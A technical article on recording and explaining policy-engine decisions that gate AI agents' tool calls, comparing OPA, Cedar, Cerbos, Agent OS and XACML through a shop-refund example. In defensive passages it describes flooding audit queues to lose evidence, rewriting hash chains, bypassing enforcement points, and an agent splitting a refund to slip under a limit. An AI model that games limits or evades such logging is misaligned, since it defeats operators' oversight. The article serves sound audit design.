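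Without these marks, a reader could not tell a deleted field from one that was never there. OPA's documentation also shows how to write a replacement that applies even if the original field did not exist. If the shop masked the customer's region that way, the refund's record would show a redacted region even if the engine had found none. The person investigating rule 4 would then have no reason to suspect a fault in the customer database. A masking rule that first checks whether the field exists avoids this.

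Masking a value that a rule tests makes an exact replay impossible. The shop can mask the customer's name, which none of its five rules uses, but not the amount or the approval status. If a rule tests a private value, the operator can keep the original in a separate store with tighter access and put a reference to it in the log.

Another option is to record a hash of the private value. Microsoft's fuller entry has an optional field for a hash of the action's arguments, so someone who still has the arguments can check that they match. But hashing hides short values poorly. If the only argument were an amount of up to 1,000 euros, specified to the cent, a computer could try all 100,000 possibilities almost instantly.

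### How much storage the records need

Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and makes ten tool calls in each, which comes to 200,000 decisions a day. The shop keeps records for 90 days, the toolkit's default, though the law may require longer. Microsoft's sample of the fuller entry is about 770 bytes without spaces. The other sizes below are assumptions, and all figures are before compression.

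| Content of each record | Size of each | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fields | 770 bytes | 154 MB | 14 GB |
| Basic fields and a 4,000-byte snapshot | 4,770 bytes | 954 MB | 86 GB |
| The same, with a 60,000-byte copy of the conversation | 64,770 bytes | 13 GB | 1.2 TB |

The conversation accounts for nearly all of the largest total because the log stores it again for every tool call. Storing each conversation once and referring to it from the ten records would reduce the total to about 194 GB. If the shop also ran checks before and after each model call and on each tool's output, it would have roughly four times as many records.

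Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to leave out the snapshot, at least for a business of this size, though it does justify choosing the snapshot's contents carefully.

### Records that never arrive

OPA normally sends its log to a remote server in batches, every five to ten minutes. If the server reports a failure, OPA keeps the batch and tries again. Operators can cap the size of the buffer of unsent events, and OPA then discards the oldest events when the buffer is full. They can instead cap the number of events per second, and OPA then discards the excess. They can also write rules that drop certain decisions. One example in the documentation drops every request that a particular rule allowed. The same filter on the refund tool would keep the denials but leave the shop unable to explain any refund it had paid.

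Microsoft's toolkit has a similar queue, which holds 1,024 events by default. When it is full, the software discards the oldest event instead of making the agent wait. After five failed attempts to export events, the software pauses exporting for 60 seconds. The shop averages 2.3 decisions a second. At ten times that rate, one event per decision would fill an empty queue in about 44 seconds, so some records would be lost before the pause ended.

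An attacker could exploit this by triggering enough harmless events to push a revealing one out of the queue. Microsoft lists its limited queue among the defences against flooding, and the limit does protect the system's memory, but it can also cause evidence to be lost.

Operators need to know when they have lost records. Microsoft requires the software to count dropped events, which shows how many are missing but not which. Its specification also proposes using "sequential entry IDs" to find gaps, but the identifiers it defines for the fuller entry are random. A counter that rises by one with each decision would work better, provided the engine assigns the number before the event enters the queue.

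For payments, the shop may prefer a slightly slower engine that, like Oathpost, stores its record before returning an answer. A tool call that waits for the answer then cannot run before the record is stored.

### What a hash chain can prove

People with access to a log can edit it. To make edits detectable, Microsoft's toolkit computes a hash of each entry and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. According to Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, this chain reveals whether someone has altered, deleted or reordered entries.

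Someone who controls the storage can still change the refund's entry without detection by recomputing every later hash, because the new chain passes all the checks. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to a place the operator cannot alter. Microsoft calls this external anchoring, but the toolkit's preview version does not do it.

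A hash also protects only the fields that go into it. Microsoft's specification hashes nine, including the action, the outcome and the general `data` field, but leaves out the policy engine's decision and the matched rule. Someone could change the decision from "deny" to "allow" and the chain would still pass verification. The specification notes the same weakness in five newer fields, including the policy version and the approver, which its next version is due to cover. Until then, an operator can copy the decision, the rule and the policy version into `data`.

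*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes two layers of hashing. A fast hash covers six fields, including the decision but not the action's arguments. When a session ends, a second, signed hash covers the full record of its events. Sato warns readers not to treat the fast hash as protection for the whole record.

Even a perfect chain provides no evidence about events outside it. It can show that the shop logged one decision before another, but not that the engine approved a refund before the bank paid it. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, points out that matching records from both sides show only that the two sides agree on what happened. To prove the order, the engine could issue an unpredictable single-use code with each approval, and the payment service could refuse any call without one. The code also needs an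 expiry time, or an agent could use an old approval months later.

### Decisions that no action follows

Many audit systems create a record only when an agent does something. B argues that such systems cannot represent the absence of an action. The shop's denied refund would leave no record, because the payment tool never ran. B proposes recording and signing every decision, including denials. OPA and Agent OS already log both approvals and denials, so the proposal matters most to operators who rely on their tools' own logs.

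If the shop changed rule 2 to escalate, a refund might wait days for a manager's approval. Staff could not tell a waiting refund from one the system had lost if the software recorded only the final answer. B would therefore have the software write an entry as soon as the wait begins. That entry shows that the refund entered the queue, but not that anyone is looking at it.

B also calls for each record to indicate whether the engine that wrote it can block the action. If the engine only advises, a recorded denial does not show that the payment did not happen. Sato goes further on completeness and would forbid any agent, application or person from suppressing or deleting a record, which would rule out filters such as OPA's.

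Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts are not standards, expire after six months and may change at any time. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is also an individual Internet-Draft. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for an IETF meeting to discuss forming a working group whose work would include a common data model for records.

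The minimum fields in these proposals are also unsettled. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), another Internet-Draft, quotes a list that includes the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and a correlation identifier. The list has no policy version, so a record could contain every field on it and still be impossible to replay.

A decision log can't include a call that never reached the policy engine. The shop can find such calls by comparing the log with the execution trace. Every run of the refund tool in the trace should have a matching decision identifier. If a payment doesn't have one, either a record is missing from the log or the agent bypassed the enforcement point.

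## Recording which rules matched and which decided

The basic fields identify the refund decision and show that it was a denial. They do not show which of the shop's five rules produced it. Many engines have a field for that, often with a name such as "matched rules", which can mean any of four things:

- A matched rule is one whose conditions all held.
- A deciding rule is a matched rule from which the combining method took the outcome.
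- A necessary rule is one without which the outcome would have been different.
- An overridden rule is a matched rule whose effect lost to that of another rule.

The list a reader needs depends on their question. A policy author checking whether rule 3 ever applies needs the matched rules, but a manager who wants to delete rule 3 needs to know how often it was necessary for the decision. A support employee who expected rule 5 to allow the refund needs to know that it matched but another rule overrode it.

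### Two denials, neither necessary

When any deny wins, rules 2 and 3 both decide the 640-euro refund, because either is enough to deny it and the combining method does not select one over the other. If the shop deleted one of them, the other would still deny the refund. Rule 5 also matches, but it would allow the refund only if the shop deleted both rules 2 and 3 and the engine ignored rule 4, which it cannot evaluate.

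Small differences in the request change these roles. All the refunds in this table are for delivered orders:

| Refund | Matched | Deciding | Necessary | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 euros, no approval, score 0.83 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | none | 5 |
| 640 euros, no approval, score 0.40 | 2, 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 450 euros, no approval, score 0.40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 1,200 euros, no approval, score 0.40 | 2 | 2 | none | none |
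| 1,200 euros, approved, score 0.40 | none | none (default) | none | none |

A rule can decide alone without being necessary to the outcome. Rule 2 denies the unapproved refund of 1,200 euros, but without rule 2 no rule would match, and the default would also deny the refund.

If the engine tests every rule and denies by default, software can work out the necessary rules from the trace. A deny rule was necessary if it was the only deny rule that matched and at least one allow rule matched. An allow rule was necessary if the engine allowed the request and no other allow rule matched. So the shop doesn't need to store a separate list of necessary rules, as long as it stores the result of every rule.

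### When the engine stops at the first match

If the first match wins instead, the engine stops at rule 2, so the log lists only that rule. Rule 2 is still unnecessary, since rule 3 would have denied the refund without it, but the log doesn't show this.

An employee who reads the log will reasonably conclude that the refund needs a manager's approval. The manager approves it, the agent tries again, and rule 3 denies the refund. Someone comparing the two log entries might think the fraud score had risen, unless they check the context snapshots and find 0.83 in both.

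Because each attempt reveals only one deny rule, a request that five independent deny rules would block can fail five times before it succeeds.

The shop could have its engine continue through the list after the first match, for the record only, without changing the decision. This would add some evaluation time to every call. Alternatively, the shop could use less computation by replaying the request with the approval changed from "none" to "granted" before anyone asks the manager. The replay would return a denial from rule 3 within moments. Unlike a replay that explains the original denial, this one should use the current policy, because that policy will apply to the next attempt.

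### Sets of facts that are enough for a denial

A list of rules also doesn't show which facts have to change. Database researchers have studied the similar problem of explaining why a query returned a particular answer. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the example of a travel website where a query for agencies that offer boat tours returns an agency called BayTours. The database has one record with the agency's phone number and two records of its boat tours, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey. The phone record and either tour record together are enough to put BayTours in the answer.

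A witness is a set of records that is enough to guarantee a result. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would also be enough. BayTours has two minimal witnesses, each containing the phone record and one tour. An older method, lineage, lists all three records together. Cheney and colleagues point out that this list does not show that only one of the two tours is needed.

The refund's denial also has two minimal witnesses:

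- the amount is 640 euros, and there is no approval (rule 2);
- the fraud score is 0.83 (rule 3).

If the log listed these together as "amount, approval, fraud score", readers might wrongly think that fixing any one of the three would release the money, or that all three had to change. The trace should therefore group the facts under the rules that used them.

Minimal witnesses are also more stable than lists of rules. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always give the same answers can have different witnesses but have the same minimal ones. Similarly, the shop could replace rules 2 and 3 with one rule that denies a refund if it is over 500 euros without approval or if the fraud score is 0.8 or more. Every refund would get the same decision, and the two sets of facts would stay the same. But the log would now show a single deciding rule, and that rule would be necessary, because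 rule 5 would allow the refund without it. A count of how often each rule was necessary therefore depends partly on how the author divided the policy into rules.

### The smallest changes that lift both denials

To get the refund allowed, staff have to break both witnesses. They can break the first by obtaining approval or by reducing the amount to at most 500 euros. Only a fraud score under 0.8 breaks the second. Rule 5 must still match afterwards, and it does, because the order remains delivered and the amount stays under 1,000 euros. That leaves two smallest sets of changes:

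| Approval | Amount | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| granted | stays at 640 euros | falls below 0.8 |
| stays at none | falls to 500 euros or less | falls below 0.8 |

Neither set can be made smaller, because leaving out either change would bring back a denial. Both sets also work under first match, since all the deny rules come before rule 5.

*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves the general result for Datalog, a family of rule languages that influenced Rego. It shows that a conclusion disappears exactly when the deletions remove at least one fact from every minimal witness, which it calls a "minimal support". In one example, a network of five links has three routes from a start to a destination. No link is on all three routes, so cutting any one link leaves a route open. Cutting two can block all three, because one of the two links is on two of the routes.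 Similarly, changing one fact can lift several denials if several deny rules test it.

The number of possible sets can grow quickly. If ten deny rules match and each has three conditions that someone could change independently, there are up to 59,049 (3^10) combinations. An operator with five rules can list them all, but one with hundreds needs a search that stops early and a way to rank the results.

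The calculation also treats every fact as equally easy to change. Lowering the refund to 500 euros would underpay a customer who is owed 640. Worse, an agent that learned of the limit might split the payment into two refunds of 320 euros, which rule 2 would allow. Nobody at the shop should edit the fraud score either, although the classifier might return a lower one if it received new evidence about the customer. If it doesn't, neither set is achievable, and staff should know that before they ask for approval.

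Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, deal with this by dividing the facts in advance into "endogenous" facts, which may count as causes, and "exogenous" facts, which are fixed background. The user may divide them differently for each question. If the shop treats the amount as fixed, only the first row of the table remains.

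*EXTree* (2026) also accounts for how hard each change would be. It is a method for attribute-based access control, in which rules test properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances. It represents a policy as a tree, finds the deepest point that a denied request reached, and searches from there for nearby points that lead to "allow", within limits on depth and the number of changes. Roles and security clearances are often fixed, while other attributes are easier to change. One version of the search examines all feasible solutions and returns the one that is easiest to carry out. A faster version returns the first solution it finds, so it could propose a smaller refund merely because it reached that branch first. *EXTree* is mainly for near misses, where a realistic correction exists, and it returns nothing if it finds no solution within its limits.

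The shop should replay the request with the changes applied before relying on them, whatever method produced them. Wording the result for a customer is a separate task.

### Which rule caused the denial?

Staff and customers are more likely to ask what caused a denial than which rules decided it. The test for a necessary rule matches a well-known philosophical account of causation. Its basic idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known version in 1973, called a cause "something that makes a difference".

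Removing only rule 2 or only rule 3 doesn't change the refund decision, so by this test neither rule seems to have caused the denial. That leaves the support desk with no reason to give the customer.

Philosophers call such a case symmetrical overdetermination: two processes each bring about the effect, and neither interrupts the other. Lewis thought these cases poor tests of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. He distinguished them from preemption, in which one potential cause stops another from taking effect. In his example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. The dictator would have died without the first assassin's shot, yet she clearly killed him. Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of events from cause to effect, which here runs from her shot through the bullet's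 flight to the death. No such chain leads from the second assassin, because he never fired.

When any deny wins, rules 2 and 3 overdetermine the denial, but when the first match wins, rule 2 preempts rule 3. Both methods deny the refund, and would still deny it if either rule were deleted, so nobody can tell the two situations apart by replaying requests and looking only at the outcomes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) discusses a similar limit, using an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it. A model that includes only the throws and the broken bottle can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, so it needs extra variables for whose rock hit. For a policy engine, the extra information is the combining method and the rule at which the engine stopped, so the trace has to contain both.

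Computer scientists have defined what counts as a cause when an outcome is overdetermined, but their definitions disagree. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. Either match would burn the forest down, and the paper counts each as a cause. Under the modified definition of 2015, the two matches together are the cause and neither is a cause by itself, because the outcome would change only if both did. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the modified definition to a forest that burns after a lightning strike and an arson attack. If either was enough to start the fire, they form one joint cause, and each has a "responsibility" of 1/2. If the fire needed both, each is a separate cause with a responsibility of 1.

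The refund contains both patterns. Rule 2 needs both of its conditions, so changing either the amount or the approval stops it from matching. Either rule 2 or rule 3 alone is enough for the decision, as in the case where either the lightning or the arson was enough.

For database answers, Meliou and colleagues define a fact's responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that someone would have to remove before the answer depended on this one. In their example, a user looks up the genres of films directed by anyone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's dark fantasies, and is surprised to find "Musical". Tim Burton's "Sweeney Todd" has a responsibility of 1/3 because two other directors named Burton also made musicals, and the user would have to remove both before "Musical" depended on the film.

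In the refund example, the amount, the missing approval and the fraud score each have a responsibility of 1/2. For the approval, k is 1 because the fraud score would have to change first. Staff can tell from a responsibility of 1/2 that one other change is needed, but not which one. The sets of changes are more useful because they list every change.

A log field shouldn't be named `cause`, because the definitions disagree about whether rule 2 is a cause. "Deciding" is safer because the combining method determines which rules the word covers.

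### What policy engines return

With each decision, Cedar returns a list of the rules that decided it, called "determining policies" because Cedar calls each rule a policy. The list includes every matching deny rule for a denial, or every matching allow rule for an approval. For the refund, the list would include rules 2 and 3, so staff would learn about both obstacles at once.

Cedar's response would leave out rule 5. In the example of Jane and Kevin's private photo, the response likewise names the rule about private photos but not the permission it overrode. The omission matters when someone works out what to change. Suppose the refund were for 1,200 euros, with the same missing approval and fraud score. Cedar's response would again name rules 2 and 3. But approval and a lower score would no longer be enough, because rule 5 does not cover refunds over 1,000 euros and the default would deny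 the request. Staff would also have to reduce the amount to 1,000 euros or less, and they could not tell this from the response.

When Cedar denies a request by default, the list of determining policies is empty. The shop should log that the request was denied by default, so that nobody mistakes the empty list for missing data.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can log which rules succeeded, but only if the policy's authors label them. Version 1.17.0 added "rule labels", according to OPA's release notes. An author writes labels, such as `team: platform`, in a structured comment above a rule, and the decision log then includes the labels of every rule that succeeded. OPA merges identical sets of labels into one entry, so if two deny rules blocked the refund and both carried only `team: payments`, the log would show a single entry for them. Each rule therefore needs its own label, such as `rule: refund-limit`.

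According to Open Policy Agent's documentation, rule identifiers go in a separate field, `ids`. The release notes for 1.17.0 announce only labels, so operators who want to use `ids` should check that their installed version writes it. The labels field is absent if no successful rule has labels, so its absence does not prove that no rule succeeded.

Neither field identifies the deciding rules. In Rego, policy authors write the combining method into the policy, and a rule that succeeds may only supply a value to another rule. A second label, such as `effect: deny`, would help a reader separate the rules that could have decided from those that only supplied values. If the author writes rule 5 to allow a refund only when no deny rule has matched, it will fail for this refund, and the log will not show that its own two conditions held.

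Within a single policy, the matched rule in an Agent OS audit entry is always the rule that decided the outcome. If the default applied, the entry lists no rule. For the refund, the entry would list rule 2.

When several policies give competing decisions, Microsoft's specification also requires the result to include the winning decision, the strategy used, the number of candidates, whether they conflicted (some allowed the action and others denied it), and a trace of how the engine resolved them. Suppose the shop kept rules 2, 3 and 5 in separate policies, with rule 2 at the highest priority, and chose the deny-overrides strategy. The result would list three candidates, a conflict, and rule 2 as the winner. Rule 3 would also be enough to deny the refund, but the strategy selects only the deny with the highest priority.

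The trace might not name rule 3 either. In the specification's example, the trace has one line giving the number of deny rules and another naming the winning rule. A trace in that form would show that a second rule denied the refund, but not which one. The conflict flag would not help, since two denials do not conflict. The required audit entry also has no field for the trace, so an operator who wants to keep it has to store it separately.

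Reporting every match is feasible. For lists of forbidden text patterns, the same specification requires the matching function to return all matching patterns, "not just the first".

Field names can also be misleading. Cerbos' *Debugging authorization decisions* describes a `matchedPolicy` field in the responses of Cerbos, another policy engine. Despite its name, the field identifies the policy that produced the decision. A Cerbos policy can contain many rules, and in the documentation's example the same policy appears for both viewing and approving a leave request. If the shop put all five of its rules in one Cerbos policy, the field would contain that policy's name for every refund the rules decided. In Agent OS, a rule marked `override: true` may replace a rule of the same name from a parent folder. The replacement happens before the engine tests anything, so the mark does not mean that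 the rule matched and lost.

| Engine | What it would return for the refund | What a reader would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | rules 2 and 3 | rule 5 |
| Open Policy Agent | labels of the rules that succeeded, if authors wrote them | which rules decided |
| Agent OS, one policy | rule 2 | rules 3 and 5 |
| Agent OS, several policies with deny-overrides | rule 2 as winner, three candidates, a conflict and a trace | possibly the names of rules 3 and 5 |
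| Cerbos | the name of the policy | all the individual rules |

An operator can recover some of the missing rules by replaying the stored request. With Cedar, running it against the allow rules alone returns every allow rule that matched, including any that a deny rule overrode. The list would contain rule 5 for the 640-euro refund and would be empty for the 1,200-euro refund. With a single Agent OS policy, the operator can repeatedly remove the rule named in the log and rerun the request until the outcome changes. For the 640-euro refund, removing rule 2 would show rule 3 as the deciding rule. Removing rule 3 as well would show rule 5, which allows the payment.

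## Recording which rules were skipped and why

A rule is skipped if it did not match, if the engine could not evaluate it, or if the engine never tested it. In the refund example, rule 1 did not match, and nobody needs to act on that. The engine could not evaluate rule 4 because the customer's region was missing, and someone should find out why it was missing. A log entry such as "skipped: 1, 4" would not show this difference.

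The word also varies between products. In NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*, "skip" is a result for a whole request, which the service returns when it cuts a batch of requests short. The trace should therefore give every skipped rule a reason code:

| Code | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `out_of_scope` | a rule for the shipping tool, when the agent calls the refund tool | usually nothing; if the rule is never in scope, look for a misspelt name |
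| `false` | rule 1, because the tool is on the list | nothing, unless the rule should have matched |
| `error` | rule 4, because the region is missing | repair the customer data, or make the rule handle a missing value |
| `not_reached` | rule 3 under "first match wins", because rule 2 has already denied the refund | replay the request without rule 2 to find out whether rule 3 matches |
| `indexed_out` | a rule for cancelled orders, which the engine's index excludes because this order is "delivered" | nothing in the policy; turn the index off to get the failed condition into the trace |
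| `merged_out` | a branch's rule that allows refunds on gift cards, which head office forbids | ask head office to change its rule, or delete the branch's |
| `inactive` | a new limit on refunds per customer, which the shop is still trying out | activate the rule once its results look right |

An inactive rule may be disabled, in which case it has no result to record, or in log-only mode. The engine still tests a log-only rule, so the trace should also include what the rule would have decided.

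Even an `out_of_scope` result can indicate a faulty rule. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule whose author typed `Uzer` instead of `User`. No request comes from a `Uzer`, so the rule never matches and never produces an error. Counting how often each rule has been in scope can reveal this kind of mistake, which a single trace can't.

### "Not applicable" and "indeterminate"

XACML, the language that ACAL is meant to succeed, distinguishes rules that do not apply from rules that fail. In version 3.0 (OASIS, 2013), a rule has a target, which defines the requests it is meant for, and a condition, which the engine tests on those requests.

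| Target | Condition | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| matches | true | the rule's effect, Permit or Deny |
| matches | false | NotApplicable |
| does not match | makes no difference | NotApplicable |
| matches | error | Indeterminate |
| error | makes no difference | Indeterminate |

The standard result NotApplicable covers both `out_of_scope` and `false`, so an operator who wants to tell them apart has to log more than that result. In the ACAL draft, OASIS removes targets from individual rules and keeps them only for whole policies.

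XACML also records which decisions a failed rule could have produced. Rule 4 could only have denied the refund, so its result is Indeterminate{D}. A failed allow rule produces Indeterminate{P}, and a policy that could have either allowed or denied the action produces Indeterminate{DP}. The engine uses these letters while it combines results, but its final answer is a plain "Indeterminate". The trace should keep the letters, because when a deny rule fails, an action it would have denied may be allowed.

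The final answer can include a status code for the cause, such as `syntax-error` or `missing-attribute`. With `missing-attribute`, the engine may list the facts it lacked, and the enforcement point may look them up and resubmit the request with them. The shop's gateway could fetch the customer's region this way. The engine must not list a fact that the request already supplied, so the exchange cannot continue indefinitely. OASIS lets engines withhold the list for security reasons.

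Some systems, including many web servers, treat NotApplicable as permission. OASIS warns that if a rule unintentionally fails to match, these systems allow access that should have been denied. For example, a web address can contain `%61` in place of the letter "a". A rule that forbids `/admin` might not match `/%61dmin`, although the server opens the same page for both. The trace would list the rule as not applicable, and the agent would reach the page. OASIS strongly recommends a general deny policy for requests that no other policy covers.

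### When the failed rule was a prohibition

If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar's engine leaves the rule out of the decision and lists the rule and the error in its response. Skipping an allow rule is safe because it can't cause a request to be approved, but skipping a deny rule can let through a request that the rule was meant to block.

Suppose a customer with no recorded region asks for a refund of 450 euros and has a fraud score of 0.40. Rules 2 and 3 do not match, rule 4 produces an error, and rule 5 matches, so Cedar allows the refund. The response lists rule 5 as the determining policy and rule 4 among the errors. If the customer lives in a sanctioned region, the shop has made a payment that its policy forbids, and the only sign is in the errors field, which the shop's software may never read.

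One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a rule that failed on the requests it should have blocked. The rule forbade connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field named `viaAdminNetwork` was true. The calling software set that field for calls from the administrators' network and left it out for all others. Every outside call therefore caused an error in the rule, so Cedar skipped it and allowed the connection under a more general permission.

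Cedar's designers decided against denying a request whenever any rule fails, because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could suddenly make it deny everything. Instead, an application can read the errors and overrule Cedar's answer. The shop should do this for payments, at least when the failed rule is a deny rule. Rule writers can prevent many of these errors by having Cedar check their rules against a schema, which describes the fields each request can contain. They can also write rules that test whether a field exists before using it.

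Strands Agents, a framework that can run Cedar before each tool call, always denies the call if Cedar reports an evaluation error, according to its documentation. The same rules and request can therefore lead to a payment in one program and a denial in another, so the record needs both Cedar's decision and the one the enforcement point carried out. For errors in the operator's own code for identifying the user or adding facts, Strands lets the operator choose whether to stop with an error, deny the call or let it proceed.

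Cerbos treated a condition that failed to evaluate as false, even in a deny rule. In July 2026, Cerbos announced in its release notes that the next version would treat such a condition as true (Cerbos, 2026). The August version instead added a strict mode, off by default, that denies the affected action (Olivier, 2026, *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*). An operator who had read only the July notes might think that upgrading was enough.

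Strict mode also avoids most of the danger that worried Cedar's designers, because an error denies only the actions that depend on the failed expression. Operators can run their policy tests in strict mode before enabling it, to find out which requests it would start to deny.

An engine that turns errors into denials should still record the original error. Without that record, staff would search the policy for a rule that forbade the action, and there might not be one. In strict evaluation, the software library *auths-policy 0.0.1-rc.10* changes "indeterminate" to "deny", keeps the original reason code and adds a message that strict mode made the change.

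### Indexing and early exit in Open Policy Agent

OPA's traces can omit rules entirely. Open Policy Agent's *Tracing* describes a trace, which OPA calls a "query explanation", as showing the exact expressions that OPA evaluated, so a rule it never evaluated does not appear. Two optimisations described in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* determine which rules OPA leaves unevaluated.

Indexing is one reason a rule can be missing from the trace. OPA builds an index from simple equality tests, such as `input.method == "GET"`, and from some text patterns. When a request arrives, OPA uses the index to find the rules that could match and evaluates only those. Rule 5's test for the status "delivered" can go into the index, but the test "amount is over 500" cannot, because it is not an equality. If the order were still in transit, OPA could exclude rule 5 without evaluating it. An employee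 who expected rule 5 to allow the refund would then find no mention of it in the trace, even though OPA skipped it only because the order had the wrong status.

The other optimisation is early exit. If several rules would all set `allow` to true, OPA stops after one of them matches, because the rest cannot change the answer. OPA checks whether it can exit early only after the index has returned the rules for a request, so the same policy can produce a short trace for one request and a longer one for another. In the documentation's example, one rule sets `allow` to true for Alice, another to false for Bob, and a third to true for administrators. OPA can exit early for Alice but not for Bob if he is an administrator, because the index then returns two rules with different values.

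If every deny rule sets `deny` to true, OPA stops at the first match. Policy authors can keep this early exit from hiding other denials by having each deny rule add its own message to a set instead. To complete the set, OPA has to evaluate all the rules that the index returns. For the 640-euro refund, the set would contain messages from both rule 2 and rule 3.

An operator can get a fuller trace by replaying the request with both optimisations turned off. Enterprise Contract's *ec opa eval*, the manual for a tool that includes OPA's evaluation command, lists the options for this as `--disable-indexing` and `--disable-early-exit`. The operator also has to add `--explain`, because tracing is off by default.

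### Rules lost when policies merge

An engine can discard a rule before it tests any conditions. Agent OS collects policies from nested folders and merges them into one list, in which a policy higher up is the parent of those below it. Microsoft's draft of 16 May 2026 removes rules in four situations:

- A child rule has the same name as a parent rule and is not marked as an override. The engine drops the child rule.
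- The child rule is marked as an override, but the parent rule is a denial. The engine drops the child rule.
- The child rule is marked as an override, and the parent rule is not a denial. The child rule replaces the parent rule.
- A child policy contains the setting `inherit: false`. The engine discards every policy above it.

Microsoft calls parent denials "immutable", but the last of these situations removes them along with everything else. Renaming a rule may also bypass a denial. In the specification's example, the top folder denies deletion with priority 200, and a subfolder has a rule of the same name that tries to allow it with priority 300. The engine drops the subfolder's rule. If that rule had a different name, the merge would keep it, and it would match first because of its higher priority and allow the deletion. That result contradicts another clause, which requires a denial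 from any source to block the action.

The audit entry lists the merged policies by name but has no field for the rules that the merge dropped. The subfolder's author would see that a rule named `no-delete` had denied the action, but might not realise that it was the parent's rule and that their own had been dropped. The operator should save the result of each merge, including every dropped rule and the rule or setting that removed it. Many requests share the same merge, so their records can refer to one stored copy.

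The draft also has conflicting clauses about errors. Agent OS can consult external engines, such as OPA or Cedar, when none of its own rules match.

| Situation | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| An external engine returns an error | skip it and try the next |
| All the external engines return errors | apply the policy's default action |
| The policy's author has set no default | use "allow" |
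| An error occurs in communicating with an external engine | deny the action |
| The engine cannot determine whether the action is permitted | do not allow it |

Suppose the shop's sanctions check runs only in an external engine, and that engine is down. A refund that no other rule covers goes through under the first three rows of the table but is denied under the last two. The clauses can be partly reconciled if the "skip" clause covers errors that the connecting software catches and reports, and the "deny" clause covers errors that interrupt the evaluation. But whether the shop pays the refund would then depend on how a programmer chose to handle a lost connection.

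If the refund goes through, the audit entry contains "allow" and no rule name, just as it would for an action the shop had no rule for. Operators should set the default to "deny", record each external engine's error, and test what their installed version does when the external engine is disconnected.

### Stopping early or testing every rule

An engine that stops as soon as it has an answer does less work but leaves more rules marked `not_reached`. These can include deny rules, even under "any deny wins". According to a message on OASIS's mailing list, evaluation under XACML's deny-overrides method ends at the first denial, and the standard leaves the order open unless the policy uses the "ordered" version. One engine might therefore deny the refund at rule 2 and another at rule 3.

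Early stopping can also hide a fault for a long time. One Cloud Please gives the example of a Cedar rule that lets people log in if they are at the primary site or have emergency access, but misspells the name of the emergency attribute. Cedar doesn't test the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so the rule works for people at the primary site and fails only when someone elsewhere needs emergency access.

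Some products let operators choose whether to evaluate every condition. Ping Identity's policy editor stops evaluating a group of conditions once the outcome is determined, but operators can turn this off to get a comprehensive audit trail. *Explain mode*, the documentation for another policy checker, describes a slower setting that tests every condition even after one has failed, but gives no figure for the slowdown.

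In Open Policy Agent's sample timings, a small policy based on user roles took 68 microseconds on average over ten runs. If testing and recording every rule took ten times as long, which is only an assumption, the decision would take 0.68 milliseconds. That is still within the budget of about 1 millisecond that the documentation suggests for decisions that have to be very fast. For the shop's 200,000 decisions a day, the extra work would take about two minutes of computing. Nobody would notice the delay, because a language model takes far longer than a millisecond to write a tool call.

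So the engine should test every rule in a policy as small as the shop's. Full testing costs more when a rule calls an outside service. If the engine requested the fraud score only when it reached rule 3, full testing would mean paying for a score on every refund that rule 2 had already denied, and sending the customer's data to the classifier unnecessarily. The engine can leave such a rule untested, as long as it records the rule as `not_reached`.

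Operators with larger policies can limit full traces to some decisions. Denials are an obvious choice because people ask about them most. The engine should also write a full trace whenever a rule fails, because the decision may still be an approval, as it was for the 450-euro refund with the failed sanctions rule.

Random samples are good for finding widespread faults but poor for answering complaints. If the shop fully traced one decision in 100, it would have 2,000 traces a day. A fault that affected one decision in 1,000 would appear in about two of them, but if a customer complained about a decision, there would be only a 1% chance that the shop had fully traced it.

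The remaining option is to build the full trace by replay when someone asks for it. *clash 0.5.5*, a program that applies permission rules to coding agents, builds its traces on request. It tests every rule, even after one has matched, and sets a `skipped_by_prior` field on any later rule whose conditions also held. This field is more informative than `not_reached` because it identifies the rules that would have matched if the engine had reached them.

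The code that builds these traces is separate from the code that makes the decisions, and the two can produce different results. Suppose a rule has one branch that denies the command `git` and another that allows `ls`. For a call to `ls`, the trace builder records that the test for `git` failed, then reaches the branch that allows `ls`. But it counts a rule as matched only if every test it recorded succeeded, so it discards the "allow" and reports a later rule's result or the default. An operator who relies on replay should compare each rebuilt trace's outcome with the recorded decision, or build the trace with the engine's own code.

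### Finding the useful entry in a long trace

A single `error` can be easy to miss in a full trace. The shop's trace covers five rules, but a bank's might cover 500, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one payment. Manetu's *Debugging Policies*, a guide to a policy engine built on OPA, warns that trace output "can be overwhelming" when several policies are involved.

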